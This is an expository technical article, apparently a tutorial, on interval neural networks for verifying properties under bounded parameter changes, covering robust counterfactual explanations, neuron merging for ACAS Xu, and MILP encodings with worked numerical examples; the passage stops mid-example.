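# Interval neural networks for reasoning about changes to a model's parameters

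## Networks with intervals for weights

An interval neural network is a neural network whose weights and biases are ranges of numbers instead of single numbers. Picking one value from every range gives an ordinary network. The interval network represents every network that can be produced this way, normally an infinite number, and a property proved for the interval network holds for all of them. This helps when a network will be retrained on new data or fine-tuned, or when somebody has altered or withdrawn part of the training data, and nobody yet knows exactly how the network will change.

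Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2019), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, introduced networks with intervals for weights to shrink an aircraft collision-avoidance network by merging its neurons. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2022), in *Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, applied them to parameter changes. They asked whether a counterfactual explanation, a changed version of an input that would have received a different decision, still receives that decision after a bank retrains its model. Most of the definitions in use come from that paper and its longer successor, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2024), *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*.

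### What a network computes, and why it changes

A feed-forward network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. The input layer holds the input, for instance eight measurements of a patient. Each neuron in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. The commonest activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones alone. With W for a layer's matrix of weights, B for its biases and V for the values of its neurons, layer i computes

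Vᵢ = max(0, Wᵢ · Vᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢ), starting from V₀ = x.

The last layer usually computes the weighted sum without applying the ReLU. A classifier then picks the class with the highest output or, if it has only one output, checks whether that output exceeds a threshold.

The weights and biases form the parameter vector θ, with d entries. The architecture (the layers and the connections between them) fixes d, and training sets the values of the entries. Even small networks have many parameters. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) trained classifiers with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons and one output, which have 1,377 parameters for a diabetes dataset with eight features.

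A network's parameters usually change after deployment. Banks regularly retrain their risk models, and healthcare institutions update their diagnostic classifiers (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, *ElliCE*, 2026). According to *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025), such updates happen because inputs drift away from the training data, people discover vulnerabilities, or regulators change their requirements. Even a benign update can badly degrade something the network used to do well. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues consider repeating the whole evaluation after each update often impractical, because it takes too much computation or time, or needs training data that is no longer available.

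Kostrzewa and Zięba distinguish eight kinds of change to a model, including retraining from a new random starting point, retraining on resampled data, flipping some of the labels, switching to a wider or deeper architecture, and perturbing the parameters at random within a bound. Interval networks fit the last of these directly. It was also the mildest change in the benchmark, altering 0.95% of test predictions on average, compared with 4.92% for resampled data and 4.57% for a new starting point. A guarantee about bounded changes therefore covers a limited class of updates, and whether real retraining stays inside the bound has to be tested empirically.

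We cannot check every changed network in that class one at a time, because parameters are real numbers and there are infinitely many candidates. Even the extremes are too numerous to check. If each of 1,377 parameters could only go up or down by a fixed amount, there would still be 2¹³⁷⁷ combinations, a number with 415 digits. Checking only the extremes can also miss the worst case. Suppose a weight w on an input of 1 gives h = max(0, w), and the later layers compute max(0, h) − 2 · max(0, h − 1). The output is 0 at w = 0, 1 at w = 1 and 0 again at w = 2, so checking only the two ends of the range [0, 2] misses the maximum of 1.

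Testing a handful of retrained networks leaves the same kind of gap, a criticism Jiang and colleagues make of earlier work. The network that matters most to a loan applicant is the one the bank will be running next year, which can't be tested because it does not exist yet.

### Arithmetic with ranges

An interval [l, u] is the set of all numbers from l to u. Arithmetic on intervals follows one principle: the result has to contain every number that the operation can give when each operand takes some value in its own interval. For a sum, the lower ends add up and so do the upper ends:

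[l₁, u₁] + [l₂, u₂] = [l₁ + l₂, u₁ + u₂].

Multiplying an interval [l, u] by a fixed number α gives [αl, αu] when α is zero or positive. A negative α swaps the ends and gives [αu, αl]. The product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their ends. For [−0.1, 0.1] · [2, 3], these products are −0.2, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, so the result is [−0.3, 0.3].

A function that never decreases can be applied to an interval by evaluating it at the two ends. ReLU never decreases, so it maps [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. For example, [−1, 2] becomes [0, 2], and [−3, −1] becomes the single value 0. These rules are much older than neural networks, and engineers use them in the same way. *Interval and fuzzy physics-augmented neural networks (iPANN and fPANN) for uncertainty quantification* (2026), a paper on modelling the mechanical behaviour of materials, builds its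 interval neurons from the rules for sums, multiples and increasing functions.

For example, a ReLU neuron might have inputs 2 and −1, weights [0.9, 1.1] and [0.4, 0.6], and bias [−0.1, 0.1]. The weighted inputs are [1.8, 2.2] and [−0.6, −0.4], which sum to [1.2, 1.8]. Adding the bias gives [1.1, 1.9], and ReLU leaves this unchanged. This interval is exact because each weight enters the sum only once, so every value in it is the output for some choice of weights and bias.

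### Distance between networks, and the set Δ

To call a change small, one needs a distance. Jiang and colleagues use the p-distance, which compares two networks of the same architecture parameter by parameter:

‖θ − θ′‖ₚ = ( |θ₁ − θ′₁|ᵖ + … + |θ_d − θ′_d|ᵖ )^(1/p).

With p = 1, the p-distance is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. With p = 2 it is Euclidean distance, and with p = ∞ it is the size of the largest single change. The 2022 paper writes the formula for weights only and notes that it can include biases too, while the 2024 paper uses the full parameter vector. One example in the 2024 paper compares two models that apply a sigmoid (an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1) to −x₁ + x₂ and to 0.8x₁ + x₂. Only the weight on x₁ differs, by 1.8, so the p-distance with p = ∞ is 1.8.

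A model shift is a function S that turns a network into another with the same architecture, at a p-distance above zero from the original. The architecture must stay the same because p-distance is undefined between networks with different numbers of parameters. Kostrzewa and Zięba therefore describe their changed models by how far the predictions move, which can be measured even when the architecture changes.

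The set of plausible model shifts, written Δ, contains every shift whose p-distance from the original network is at most a chosen number δ > 0:

Δ = { S : ‖θ − S(θ)‖ₚ ≤ δ }.

"Plausible" here reflects a modelling assumption that a model retrained regularly on a little new data will change only a little each time. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers could estimate δ from the distances between past versions.

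### From Δ to a box

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal define an interval neural network as a layered network in which each weight and bias is an interval with a lower and an upper bound. If the two bounds are equal in every interval, the network is an ordinary one. Choosing one value from each interval also gives an ordinary network, and the interval network's output for a given input is the set of outputs that all such choices can produce.

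The interval abstraction of a network under Δ is the interval neural network with the same architecture and with each parameter θᵢ replaced by the interval [θᵢ − δ, θᵢ + δ]. The parameter vectors within these intervals form a d-dimensional box, the weight box, which is centred on the original network's parameters and has sides of length 2δ. Marzari, Leofante and colleagues (2024), in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, call a network whose parameters all lie in these intervals a realization. A realization has the same parameters for every input, so any claim about two inputs at once must use the same weights for both.

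Does the box contain every network that a shift in Δ can produce? It does, and the proof is short. Take a shift with p-distance at most δ, where p is positive and finite, and raise both sides of the inequality to the power p:

|θ₁ − θ′₁|ᵖ + … + |θ_d − θ′_d|ᵖ ≤ δᵖ.

Every term on the left is nonnegative, so each is at most δᵖ. Taking the p-th root gives |θᵢ − θ′ᵢ| ≤ δ for every i, so θ′ᵢ lies in [θᵢ − δ, θᵢ + δ]. For p = ∞, the largest change is at most δ by assumption, so the same bound holds.

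Both papers by Jiang and colleagues state this result for 0 ≤ p ≤ ∞, but it fails at p = 0, where distance is usually defined as the number of parameters that differ. The two models in the example above differ in one parameter, so their distance would be 1. With δ = 1, the shift between them would belong to Δ even though the parameter moved by 1.8, and the same would be true however far it moved. The results need p > 0, and the later theory does not depend on the case p = 0.

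### When the box is larger than Δ

With p = ∞, the box and Δ describe the same networks, except that the box includes the original network, which the definition of a shift excludes. For any smaller p, the box also contains other networks that Δ excludes. Jiang and colleagues point out, for example, that a network with every weight at the upper end of its interval satisfies the bound for p = ∞ but violates it for p = 2. The box is therefore an over-approximation of Δ, meaning a set that contains everything in Δ and possibly more.

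The box can allow a neuron's sum to change much more than Δ does. Take one neuron with 100 inputs, all equal to 1, a fixed bias, and δ = 0.1. In the box, each weight can rise by 0.1 independently of the others, so the sum can rise by 100 · 0.1 = 10. For p = 2, Δ describes the Euclidean ball of radius 0.1, where the squares of the 100 changes can add up to at most 0.01. The sum then rises most when every weight rises by 0.01, for a total of 1. For p = 1, the absolute values of the changes can add up to at most 0.1, so the sum can move by at most 0.1.

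| p | What may not exceed δ = 0.1 | Largest move of the neuron's sum | p-distance from the centre to a corner of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the total of all changes | 0.1 | 10 |
| 2 | the Euclidean length of the change | 1 | 1 |
| ∞ | the largest single change | 10 | 0.1 |

The last column shows the same mismatch in terms of the parameters. At a corner of the box, all d parameters have moved by δ, so the corner is at Euclidean distance δ√d from the centre. For the classifier with 1,377 parameters, that is about 37 times δ. The ball also fills a smaller share of the box as the number of parameters grows, from 79% with two parameters to about 0.25% with ten.

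A property that holds throughout the box also holds throughout Δ, for any positive p, but a property that fails somewhere in the box may still hold throughout Δ. For example, suppose the neuron's sum is 5 in the original network and the property is that it stays positive. Under the Euclidean bound, the sum stays between 4 and 6, so the property holds. In the box, the sum ranges from −5 to 15, so the proof fails. Jiang and colleagues avoid this mismatch by setting p = ∞ in all their experiments.

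Another weakness of both boxes and balls is that their shape does not depend on what the parameters do. Turbal and colleagues use an ellipsoid shaped by the curvature of the training loss. It is long in directions where the parameters can change without making the fit much worse, and short in the others. For neural networks, they apply it only to the last layer. They acknowledge that a box may sometimes match the real uncertainty better.

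Their more awkward finding is that the same δ can give sets of realizations that behave quite differently, even for two networks that compute the same function. A ReLU network's function doesn't change if one multiplies the weights and biases of a hidden layer by a positive number α and divides the next layer's weights by α. For example, y = 1 · max(0, 1 · x) and y = 0.1 · max(0, 10 · x) both return max(0, x). If we widen both weights in each network by δ = 0.1 in each direction, keep the biases at zero and set x = 1, the first network's output ranges from 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81 to 1.1 · 1.1 = 1.21. In the second, the outer weight ranges from 0 to 0.2, so the output ranges from 0 to 0.2 · 10.1 = 2.02.

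Turbal and colleagues turn this into a theorem about ReLU networks with one hidden layer and a negative final bias. They require δ to be small enough to exclude networks whose last layer is all zeros, since those put every input in the same class. They also require it to be large enough that a change of that size, in either layer, moves the output by some noticeable amount. If α is large enough, no δ meets both conditions. They suggest a separate radius for each layer or each parameter as a possible remedy. The single δ comes from the interval abstraction, and the definition of an interval neural network already allows intervals of different widths.

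### A network with two inputs

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the construction on a network small enough to write out. It has inputs x₀ and x₁, two hidden ReLU neurons h₀ and h₁, two outputs y₀ and y₁, and biases of zero. The hidden neurons compute

h₀ = max(0, x₀ − x₁) and h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₀),

and the outputs pass them on unchanged, y₀ = h₀ and y₁ = h₁. The network assigns an input to class 0 if y₀ is the larger output and to class 1 if y₁ is. In effect it reports which of the two inputs is greater.

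For δ = 0.1 and p = ∞ the eight weights widen as follows.

| Connection | Weight | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ to h₀ | 1 | [0.9, 1.1] |
| x₁ to h₀ | −1 | [−1.1, −0.9] |
| x₀ to h₁ | −1 | [−1.1, −0.9] |
| x₁ to h₁ | 1 | [0.9, 1.1] |
| h₀ to y₀ | 1 | [0.9, 1.1] |
| h₁ to y₀ | 0 | [−0.1, 0.1] |
| h₀ to y₁ | 0 | [−0.1, 0.1] |
| h₁ to y₁ | 1 | [0.9, 1.1] |

Taken literally, the definition would also widen the four biases to [−0.1, 0.1]. The example keeps them at exactly 0, so its weight box has eight dimensions and 256 corners, each at Euclidean distance 0.1 · √8 ≈ 0.28 from the original network. Written as formulas, the interval network is

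h₀ = max(0, [0.9, 1.1] · x₀ + [−1.1, −0.9] · x₁)

h₁ = max(0, [−1.1, −0.9] · x₀ + [0.9, 1.1] · x₁)

y₀ = [0.9, 1.1] · h₀ + [−0.1, 0.1] · h₁

y₁ = [−0.1, 0.1] · h₀ + [0.9, 1.1] · h₁.

The intervals around zero let h₁ raise y₀ in some realizations and lower it in others, although h₁ has no influence on y₀ in the original network. Both hidden neurons can also be positive in a realization, for instance when x₀ and x₁ are equal and positive, the positive hidden weights are 1.1, and the negative ones are −0.9. This is impossible in the original network because x₀ − x₁ and x₁ − x₀ have opposite signs.

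### Which networks, and how precisely

An analysis of an interval network can be too pessimistic for two unrelated reasons. The intervals may contain networks that nobody meant to include, or the computed output range may be wider than the true range, which runs from the lowest to the highest output that any realization gives.

The set of networks the intervals contain depends on δ, p and whether all parameters get the same width. The precision of the output bounds depends on the calculation method, and several methods work for the same interval network. Interval propagation requires the least computation. It applies the rules for sums, products and ReLU layer by layer, carrying one interval per neuron. It treats the neurons in a layer as independent, even when they depend on the same earlier weights. Its bounds always contain every possible output but can be wider than necessary. CROWN is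 an existing method that traces linear bounds backwards from the output to the input. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) extends it to networks with interval weights and biases.

The papers do not always separate what an interval network's output is from how it is calculated. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal define the output as the set of results over all choices of weights, without specifying a method of calculation. The 2022 paper by Jiang and colleagues defines it by passing intervals from layer to layer, so the method is part of the definition. For the actual tests, both definitions lead to a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Marzari and colleagues prove, however, that deciding exactly whether two realizations fall on opposite sides of a decision threshold is NP-complete, so no known algorithm for it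 stays fast as the network grows.

Both kinds of excess are conservative, so a successful proof remains valid. A failed proof is harder to interpret, because it can mean that a shift in Δ breaks the property, that only networks outside Δ break it, or that no realization breaks it and the bounds are too loose. More computation can tighten loose bounds, but it can't help with the neuron with 100 inputs, whose range of −5 to 15 is already exact for the box. Under the Euclidean bound, that neuron's sum never drops below 4, but proving this requires reasoning about a smaller set of networks than the box.

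## Merging neurons in an aircraft collision-avoidance network

Interval weights are older than the problem of model changes. In the 1990s, researchers used them to make networks predict ranges. *A Neural Network with Interval Weights and Its Application to Fuzzy Regression* (Ishibuchi, Okada and Tanaka, 1992) trains interval weights and biases on interval target outputs. *Neural Networks with Interval Weights for Nonlinear Mappings of Interval Vectors* (Kwon, Ishibuchi and Tanaka, 1994) does the same with interval inputs.

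In 2019, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal used interval weights for a different purpose: to bound the outputs of a single trained network with fixed weights over a set of inputs. The network was too large for their solver, so they built a smaller one with interval weights, whose possible outputs include everything the original can output, and analysed that instead. If the smaller network can never produce an unsafe output, neither can the original.

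Their test case was ACAS Xu, a family of 45 networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft to avoid collisions. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes each network as having five inputs for the state of the aircraft, 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, and five outputs, the lowest of which determines the advisory. The networks are tiny by current standards, but each ReLU either passes its total on or outputs zero, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive neurons, and a verifier has to rule out errors in all of them. Merging neurons reduces the number of possible patterns by lowering the exponent.

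### Building the smaller network

The construction first divides the neurons of each hidden layer into groups. Each group becomes one neuron of the smaller network. The input and output layers stay as they are, so both networks take the same inputs and give the same kind of output.

Now take a group A of n neurons and a group B in the next layer. Among all the weights on connections from A to B, let w_min be the lowest and w_max the highest. The connection between the two merged neurons gets the interval

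[n · w_min, n · w_max].

The bias of the merged neuron B runs from the lowest to the highest bias in its group, without the factor n.

In the paper's example, two neurons feed two others through weights of 7, 10, 8 and 11. Multiplying the lowest and highest weights by two, the number of neurons in the source group, gives the merged connection the interval [14, 22].

The interval [7, 11] contains all four original weights, but we still have to multiply it by the factor. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal show why with a very small network. An input of 1 reaches two hidden neurons through weights of 1, and both pass their value to the output through weights of 1, so the output is 2. If we merge the hidden neurons and keep the outgoing weight at 1, only one neuron contributes, and the smaller network's only possible output is 1, which is wrong. With the factor, the outgoing weight is 2 and the output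 is 2 again.

### Why no output gets lost

The method relies on a theorem that, for every input, the merged network's possible outputs include the original network's output. *Abstract Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2020) gives the clearer version of the proof, which goes layer by layer and shows that each merged neuron can take the average value of the neurons it replaces.

Suppose the n neurons of a group have values v₁, …, vₙ with average v̄, and send them to some neuron in the next layer through weights w₁, …, wₙ. Their joint contribution is w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ. The merged neuron has the value v̄, so it makes the same contribution if its weight is

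w = (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) / v̄.

This weight has to lie in the interval that the construction provides. If no value is negative, replacing every weight in the sum by w_min can only lower the sum, which gives

w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ ≥ w_min · (v₁ + … + vₙ) = w_min · n · v̄.

Dividing by v̄ gives w ≥ n · w_min, and the same argument with w_max gives w ≤ n · w_max. If all the values are zero, v̄ is also zero and any weight works. The factor n appears because one neuron with the average value replaces n neurons.

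The receiving neurons may also belong to one group. Their totals before the ReLU differ, and the merged neuron has to output the average of their outputs after it. Because ReLU is continuous, some total between the smallest and the largest gives this average. The merged neuron can reach that total by interpolating between the weights and biases of the neurons with those two extreme totals, since its intervals contain all the values in between. The same argument applies to the next layer. Each output neuron is in its own group, so its average is the original output.

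Suppose the source neurons have the values 3 and 1, the biases are zero, and the weights are 7 and 10 to one target neuron and 8 and 11 to the other. The targets receive 7 · 3 + 10 · 1 = 31 and 8 · 3 + 11 · 1 = 35, which average 33. The merged source neuron has the value 2, so it needs a weight of 16.5 to produce this average. That weight is inside the interval [14, 22], but the interval also allows every total from 28 to 44, while the original totals were only 31 and 35. Merging causes this extra range, which carries into the next layer.

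The proof fails if a source neuron has a negative value. If the source neurons have the values 3 and −1, the first target receives 7 · 3 − 10 · 1 = 11. Their average is 1, so the merged neuron would need a weight of 11, which is outside [14, 20], twice the range from 7 to 10. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal state this step for arbitrary real numbers, but their proof in the supplement works only for non-negative ones. This is harmless in their setting, because ReLU never outputs a negative number and the method doesn't merge inputs.

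They also expected the construction to carry over easily to other activation functions, but Sotoudeh and Thakur showed that it can fail for Leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative totals instead of replacing them with zero. In their example, an input of 1 gives two hidden neurons the values 1 and −0.5. The network's three outputs are the sum of these values (0.5), the first value (1) and the second (−0.5). After merging, one hidden neuron feeds all three outputs through weights that are never negative. No choice of those weights can give outputs with opposite signs, so the merged network cannot produce the original output.

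Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that for any activation function that gives both positive and negative values, there is some network and some grouping for which merging loses the true output. Merging is always sound if the function is continuous and never negative. For other functions, they add a constant to the activations, large enough to make them all non-negative on the inputs of interest, and cancel its effect in the next layer. This adds at most one neuron per layer. For the hyperbolic tangent, which never goes below −1, a constant of 1 is enough.

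### From intervals to linear constraints

To find the merged network's highest and lowest outputs, Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal translate the network into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which a commercial solver such as Gurobi can solve.

The translation eliminates the weights from the program. If each weight were a variable that the solver could choose from its interval, it would be multiplied by the value of the neuron feeding into it, which is also a variable, and the product of two variables is not linear. For a non-negative neuron value x and a weight w in [l, u], the product w · x ranges from l · x to u · x. Both bounds are linear in x because l and u are fixed numbers, so the program can bound the product without including w.

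For a neuron with incoming values x₁, …, xₙ, weight intervals [l₁, u₁], …, [lₙ, uₙ] and bias interval [b_l, b_u], the output x has to satisfy four constraints:

x ≥ l₁x₁ + … + lₙxₙ + b_l

x ≥ 0

x ≤ u₁x₁ + … + uₙxₙ + b_u + M · q

x ≤ M · (1 − q).

The variable q is either 0 or 1, and M is a constant larger than any total that can occur in the network. When q = 0, the neuron is active and its output lies between the lowest and highest possible totals. M is large enough that the last constraint has no effect. When q = 1, the last constraint forces the output to zero, and M makes the third constraint ineffective. The first constraint still requires the lowest possible total to be zero or less, because otherwise the neuron could not be inactive.

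The same neuron, with weight intervals [0.9, 1.1] and [0.4, 0.6] and bias interval [−0.1, 0.1], now receives incoming values of 2 and 1. The lowest total is 1.8 + 0.4 − 0.1 = 2.1 and the highest is 2.2 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 2.9. Setting q = 1 would require both x = 0 and x ≥ 2.1, so q must be 0 and x lies between 2.1 and 2.9.

Together, these constraints for every neuron describe the whole network. The solver then maximises and minimises each output in turn, subject to linear constraints on the inputs. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal prove that for one layer the constraints allow exactly the values that the intervals allow. The next section discusses whether this also holds for a weight box with several layers.

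Eliminating the weights, like merging, requires non-negative incoming values. When an incoming value x is negative, l · x becomes the upper bound and u · x the lower bound. If the second incoming value in the example is −1 instead of 1, the constraints give a range from 1.8 − 0.4 − 0.1 = 1.3 to 2.2 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 1.7. This is narrower than the true range of [1.1, 1.9], found earlier by interval arithmetic. The error is dangerous because a solver could certify a property that some realizations violate. The constraints can even contradict each other. With −1 as the only incoming value, a weight in [0.4, 0.6] and a bias of 1, the neuron's value would have to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.4.

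Later hidden layers are safe because their inputs come out of a ReLU and so cannot be negative, but the first hidden layer is safe only if the network's inputs are non-negative. Jiang and colleagues, who use the same constraints for retrained models, meet this condition by rescaling each continuous feature to between 0 and 1, subtracting its minimum and dividing by its range, and by turning each category into features that are either 0 or 1. The condition could still fail for a new applicant whose income is below the lowest in the data used for the rescaling. For a single known input, swapping l and u wherever the input is negative fixes the problem.

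The ACAS Xu aircraft networks are harder to handle because two of their five inputs are angles, which can be negative. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal do not mention rescaling these inputs or swapping the bounds.

### What merging did for ACAS Xu

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal experimented on one ACAS Xu network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and they mention similar behaviour on several others. They reduced the network to 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 merged neurons. These counts must be per layer, because six layers need at least six neurons. For each size, they drew 30 random groupings. The table shows what these sizes imply for the whole network.

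| Neurons per hidden layer | Average group size | Hidden neurons | Weights and biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 12 | 57 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 24 | 149 |
| 8 | 6.25 | 48 | 453 |
| 16 | 3.1 | 96 | 1,541 |
| 32 | 1.6 | 192 | 5,637 |
| 50 (unmerged) | 1 | 300 | 13,305 |

Building the merged network and writing out its constraints took gradually longer as the number of neurons rose. Solving the program took the longest, and the solving time rose steeply beyond a certain network size. Gurobi did not finish on the unmerged network.

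The upper bound on the output, by contrast, fell as the number of merged neurons grew, with the largest drops at the smallest sizes. The lower bound was 0 in every run, but this is uninformative because the paper's definition of a network also applies ReLU to the output layer, so no output can be below 0.

Large groups give loose bounds because merging ignores how many of the positive and negative contributions cancel in the original network. For example, if the weights between two groups of 25 neurons range from −0.5 to 0.5, the merged connection has the interval [−12.5, 12.5]. Its upper end corresponds to a network in which all 25 neurons contribute with the highest weight found anywhere between the groups. The bounds can loosen again in this way at every layer.

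The choice of groups matters as well as their number. With two neurons per layer, the upper bound differed by a factor of 2 between random groupings. Suppose four neurons, each with the value 1, feed a target through weights of 1, 1, 5 and 5, so the target receives 12. Merging the neurons with equal weights gives the exact intervals [2, 2] and [10, 10], and the total is still 12. Pairing each weight of 1 with a weight of 5 gives [2, 10] twice, so the total can be anything from 4 to 20. Random grouping ignores these differences in weight. A later paper, *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement*, merges neurons that behave alike, judged partly by their output ranges, and uses counterexamples to refine the merged network.

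The experiment doesn't show how good the bounds were, because the solver never finished on the original network and so the true output range is unknown. The paper also does not check the bounds against a safety property. One NeurIPS reviewer of Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal's paper called the network "rather toy" and objected that a single experiment without a comparison to other methods could not show whether the approach was useful. I think that objection is fair for the speed-up, but it doesn't affect the theorem.

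The size of the constant M may also have contributed to the solver's failure. A MILP solver usually starts by letting q take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an easier problem and a rough bound. It then tries q = 0 and q = 1 separately where the bound is too weak. With M = 1,000, setting q = 0.01 raises the upper limit on x by 10, while the last constraint only limits x to 990. The rough bounds are then nearly useless, and the solver has to try many more combinations. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal estimated M from the overall size of the weights, biases and inputs, which tends to make it large.

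Verifiers have since become much better at handling the unmerged networks. According to Kaulen and colleagues, verifying ACAS Xu originally took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Their 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 network-property pairs. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, combines fast linear bounds with a search over cases. When it uses a MILP on smaller networks, it first computes tight bounds for the individual neurons. Merging is therefore no longer the obvious way to verify a network of 300 neurons.

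### One network or many

Jiang and colleagues kept the interval weights and the constraints but dropped the merging, so the width of their intervals comes from δ alone. In the merged aircraft network, the realizations are a by-product of the construction and aren't meant to be used on a plane. The proof only requires that some realization match the original network's output on each input, and different inputs may have different matching realizations. Jiang and colleagues' intervals instead describe retraining, so the realizations are the networks that the bank might actually run, and the same one will have to serve every applicant.

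One could both widen the weights and merge neurons, because the merging theorem also covers networks that already have interval weights. Widening the weights 7, 10, 8 and 11 by δ = 0.1 before merging gives [13.8, 22.2] instead of [14, 22]. But merging also multiplies δ by the group size, so in a group of 25 neurons, a δ of 0.1 pushes each end of the interval out by 2.5.

Without merging, the program is as large as it would be for the original network, with one binary variable per hidden neuron. For a single input, it is harder than the original problem. An ordinary network's output can be computed directly from a known input, but interval weights require a search because a neuron may be active in some realizations and inactive in others.

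The method reduces the number of networks to examine. The diabetes classifier with 1,377 parameters has 64 hidden neurons, so one program with 64 binary variables replaces 2¹³⁷⁷ corner networks and all the networks between them. In the worst case, the solver may still have to check 2⁶⁴ patterns of active and inactive neurons. Jiang and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 6 to 20 neurons each, so they needed at most 40 binary variables. That is fewer than in the aircraft network after Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal merged it down to eight neurons per layer.

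## What interval arithmetic loses on a small network, and the cost of an exact answer

Merging neurons loosens the bounds because it allows weights that the original network never had. Even without merging, when every interval has width 2δ, the computed output range can be wider than the true one. The two-input network from the first section is small enough to show why. It assigns an input to class 0 if x₀ is larger and to class 1 if x₁ is larger. With δ = 0.1, its eight weights become intervals and its biases stay at 0.

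For the input [2.5, 2], the total arriving at h₀ is lowest at 0.9 · 2.5 − 1.1 · 2 = 0.05 and highest at 1.1 · 2.5 − 0.9 · 2 = 0.95. The total arriving at h₁ runs from −0.95 to −0.05, so h₁ is 0 in every realization. The outputs are therefore

y₀ = [0.9, 1.1] · [0.05, 0.95] = [0.045, 1.045]

y₁ = [−0.1, 0.1] · [0.05, 0.95] = [−0.095, 0.095].

The table adds three inputs that Jiang and colleagues use in their own example.

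| Input | h₀ | h₁ | y₀ | y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2] | 0 | [0.7, 1.3] | [−0.13, 0.13] | [0.63, 1.43] |
| [2.1, 2] | [0, 0.51] | [0, 0.31] | [−0.031, 0.592] | [−0.051, 0.392] |
| [2.5, 2] | [0.05, 0.95] | 0 | [0.045, 1.045] | [−0.095, 0.095] |
| [2.6, 2] | [0.14, 1.06] | 0 | [0.126, 1.166] | [−0.106, 0.106] |

Jiang and colleagues let the interval network assign a class only if the lower end of that class's output exceeds the upper end of the other's. By this rule, [1, 2] belongs to class 1 and [2.6, 2] to class 0, whichever realization the bank ends up with. The rule correctly gives no class for [2.1, 2]. The original network assigns this input to class 0, but the realization with hidden weights of 0.9 and −1.1 into h₀ and of −0.9 and 1.1 into h₁ has h₀ = 0 and h₁ = 0.31, so it assigns the input to class 1.

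### Two outputs that depend on the same neuron

The rule gives no class for [2.5, 2] either, because y₀ can be as low as 0.045 and y₁ as high as 0.095. But no single realization produces both values. For y₀ to be 0.045, h₀ has to be 0.05, and for y₁ to be 0.095, h₀ has to be 0.95. Since h₁ is always 0, the difference between the outputs is

y₀ − y₁ = (w₀ − w₁) · h₀,

where w₀ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and w₁ in [−0.1, 0.1]. The bracket is at least 0.8 and h₀ is at least 0.05, so y₀ exceeds y₁ by at least 0.04 in every realization. All of them put [2.5, 2] in class 0.

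A better method for computing each output's range would not help, because both ranges are already exact. Each of the four endpoints is the output of some realization. Separate MILPs that minimise y₀ and maximise y₁ would return 0.045 and 0.095 again, so the comparison would still fail. It fails because it uses only the two ranges, which do not show that both outputs depend on h₀.

We can instead minimise y₀ − y₁ in one program. Both outputs then have to use the same value of h₀, and the minimum is 0.04. This takes less work than computing the separate ranges. With m classes, the rule of Jiang and colleagues needs one lower bound and m − 1 upper bounds, while minimising the differences takes only m − 1 programs, one for each rival class.

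Interval propagation can do the same if we subtract the outputs before propagating. The difference y₀ − y₁ is the output of a network whose last layer has the weights [0.8, 1.2] on h₀ and [−1.2, −0.8] on h₁. Propagating [2.5, 2] through it gives [0.04, 1.14], whose lower end is again the true minimum.

For inputs of the form [x₀, 2], every realization chooses class 0 once x₀ exceeds 22/9 ≈ 2.44. The rule with separate ranges confirms this only above 18/7 ≈ 2.57. Somebody who starts at [1, 2] and wants a change that survives retraining would therefore have to raise x₀ by about 1.57 to satisfy the rule, when 1.45 would be enough.

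The biases matter more than this. If they could also move by 0.1, even [2.6, 2] would fail. One network in the box would give h₀ = 0.04, y₀ = 0.9 · 0.04 − 0.1 = −0.064 and y₁ = 0.1 · 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.104. Because the box contains this network, no method could complete the proof.

### One hidden layer with one output

For a single input, interval arithmetic gives the exact output range of a network with one hidden layer and one output. The input is fixed, and each hidden neuron has its own incoming weights and bias, so the hidden neurons vary independently, and every combination of values from their ranges occurs in some realization. Each hidden value then enters the output once, through a weight that appears nowhere else. Every number in the sum can therefore take its worst value regardless of the others, as interval arithmetic assumes.

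This applies to the 2022 experiments by Jiang and colleagues, whose classifiers had one hidden layer and a single sigmoid output. They compared the value before the sigmoid with zero. Interval propagation would have given them the same ranges as the MILP, without a solver. Their 2024 networks had two hidden layers, so the two methods can give different ranges.

### What a second hidden layer loses

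An input of 1 feeds one neuron, a, which feeds two neurons, b and c. The weight from c to the output is −1, all other weights are 1, and all biases are exactly 0, so the original output is b − c = 1 − 1 = 0. Each weight then becomes an interval that extends 0.1 on either side of its original value.

Propagation gives a = [0.9, 1.1], and then b and c both get [0.9, 1.1] · [0.9, 1.1] = [0.81, 1.21]. The output is

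[0.9, 1.1] · [0.81, 1.21] + [−1.1, −0.9] · [0.81, 1.21] = [−0.602, 0.602].

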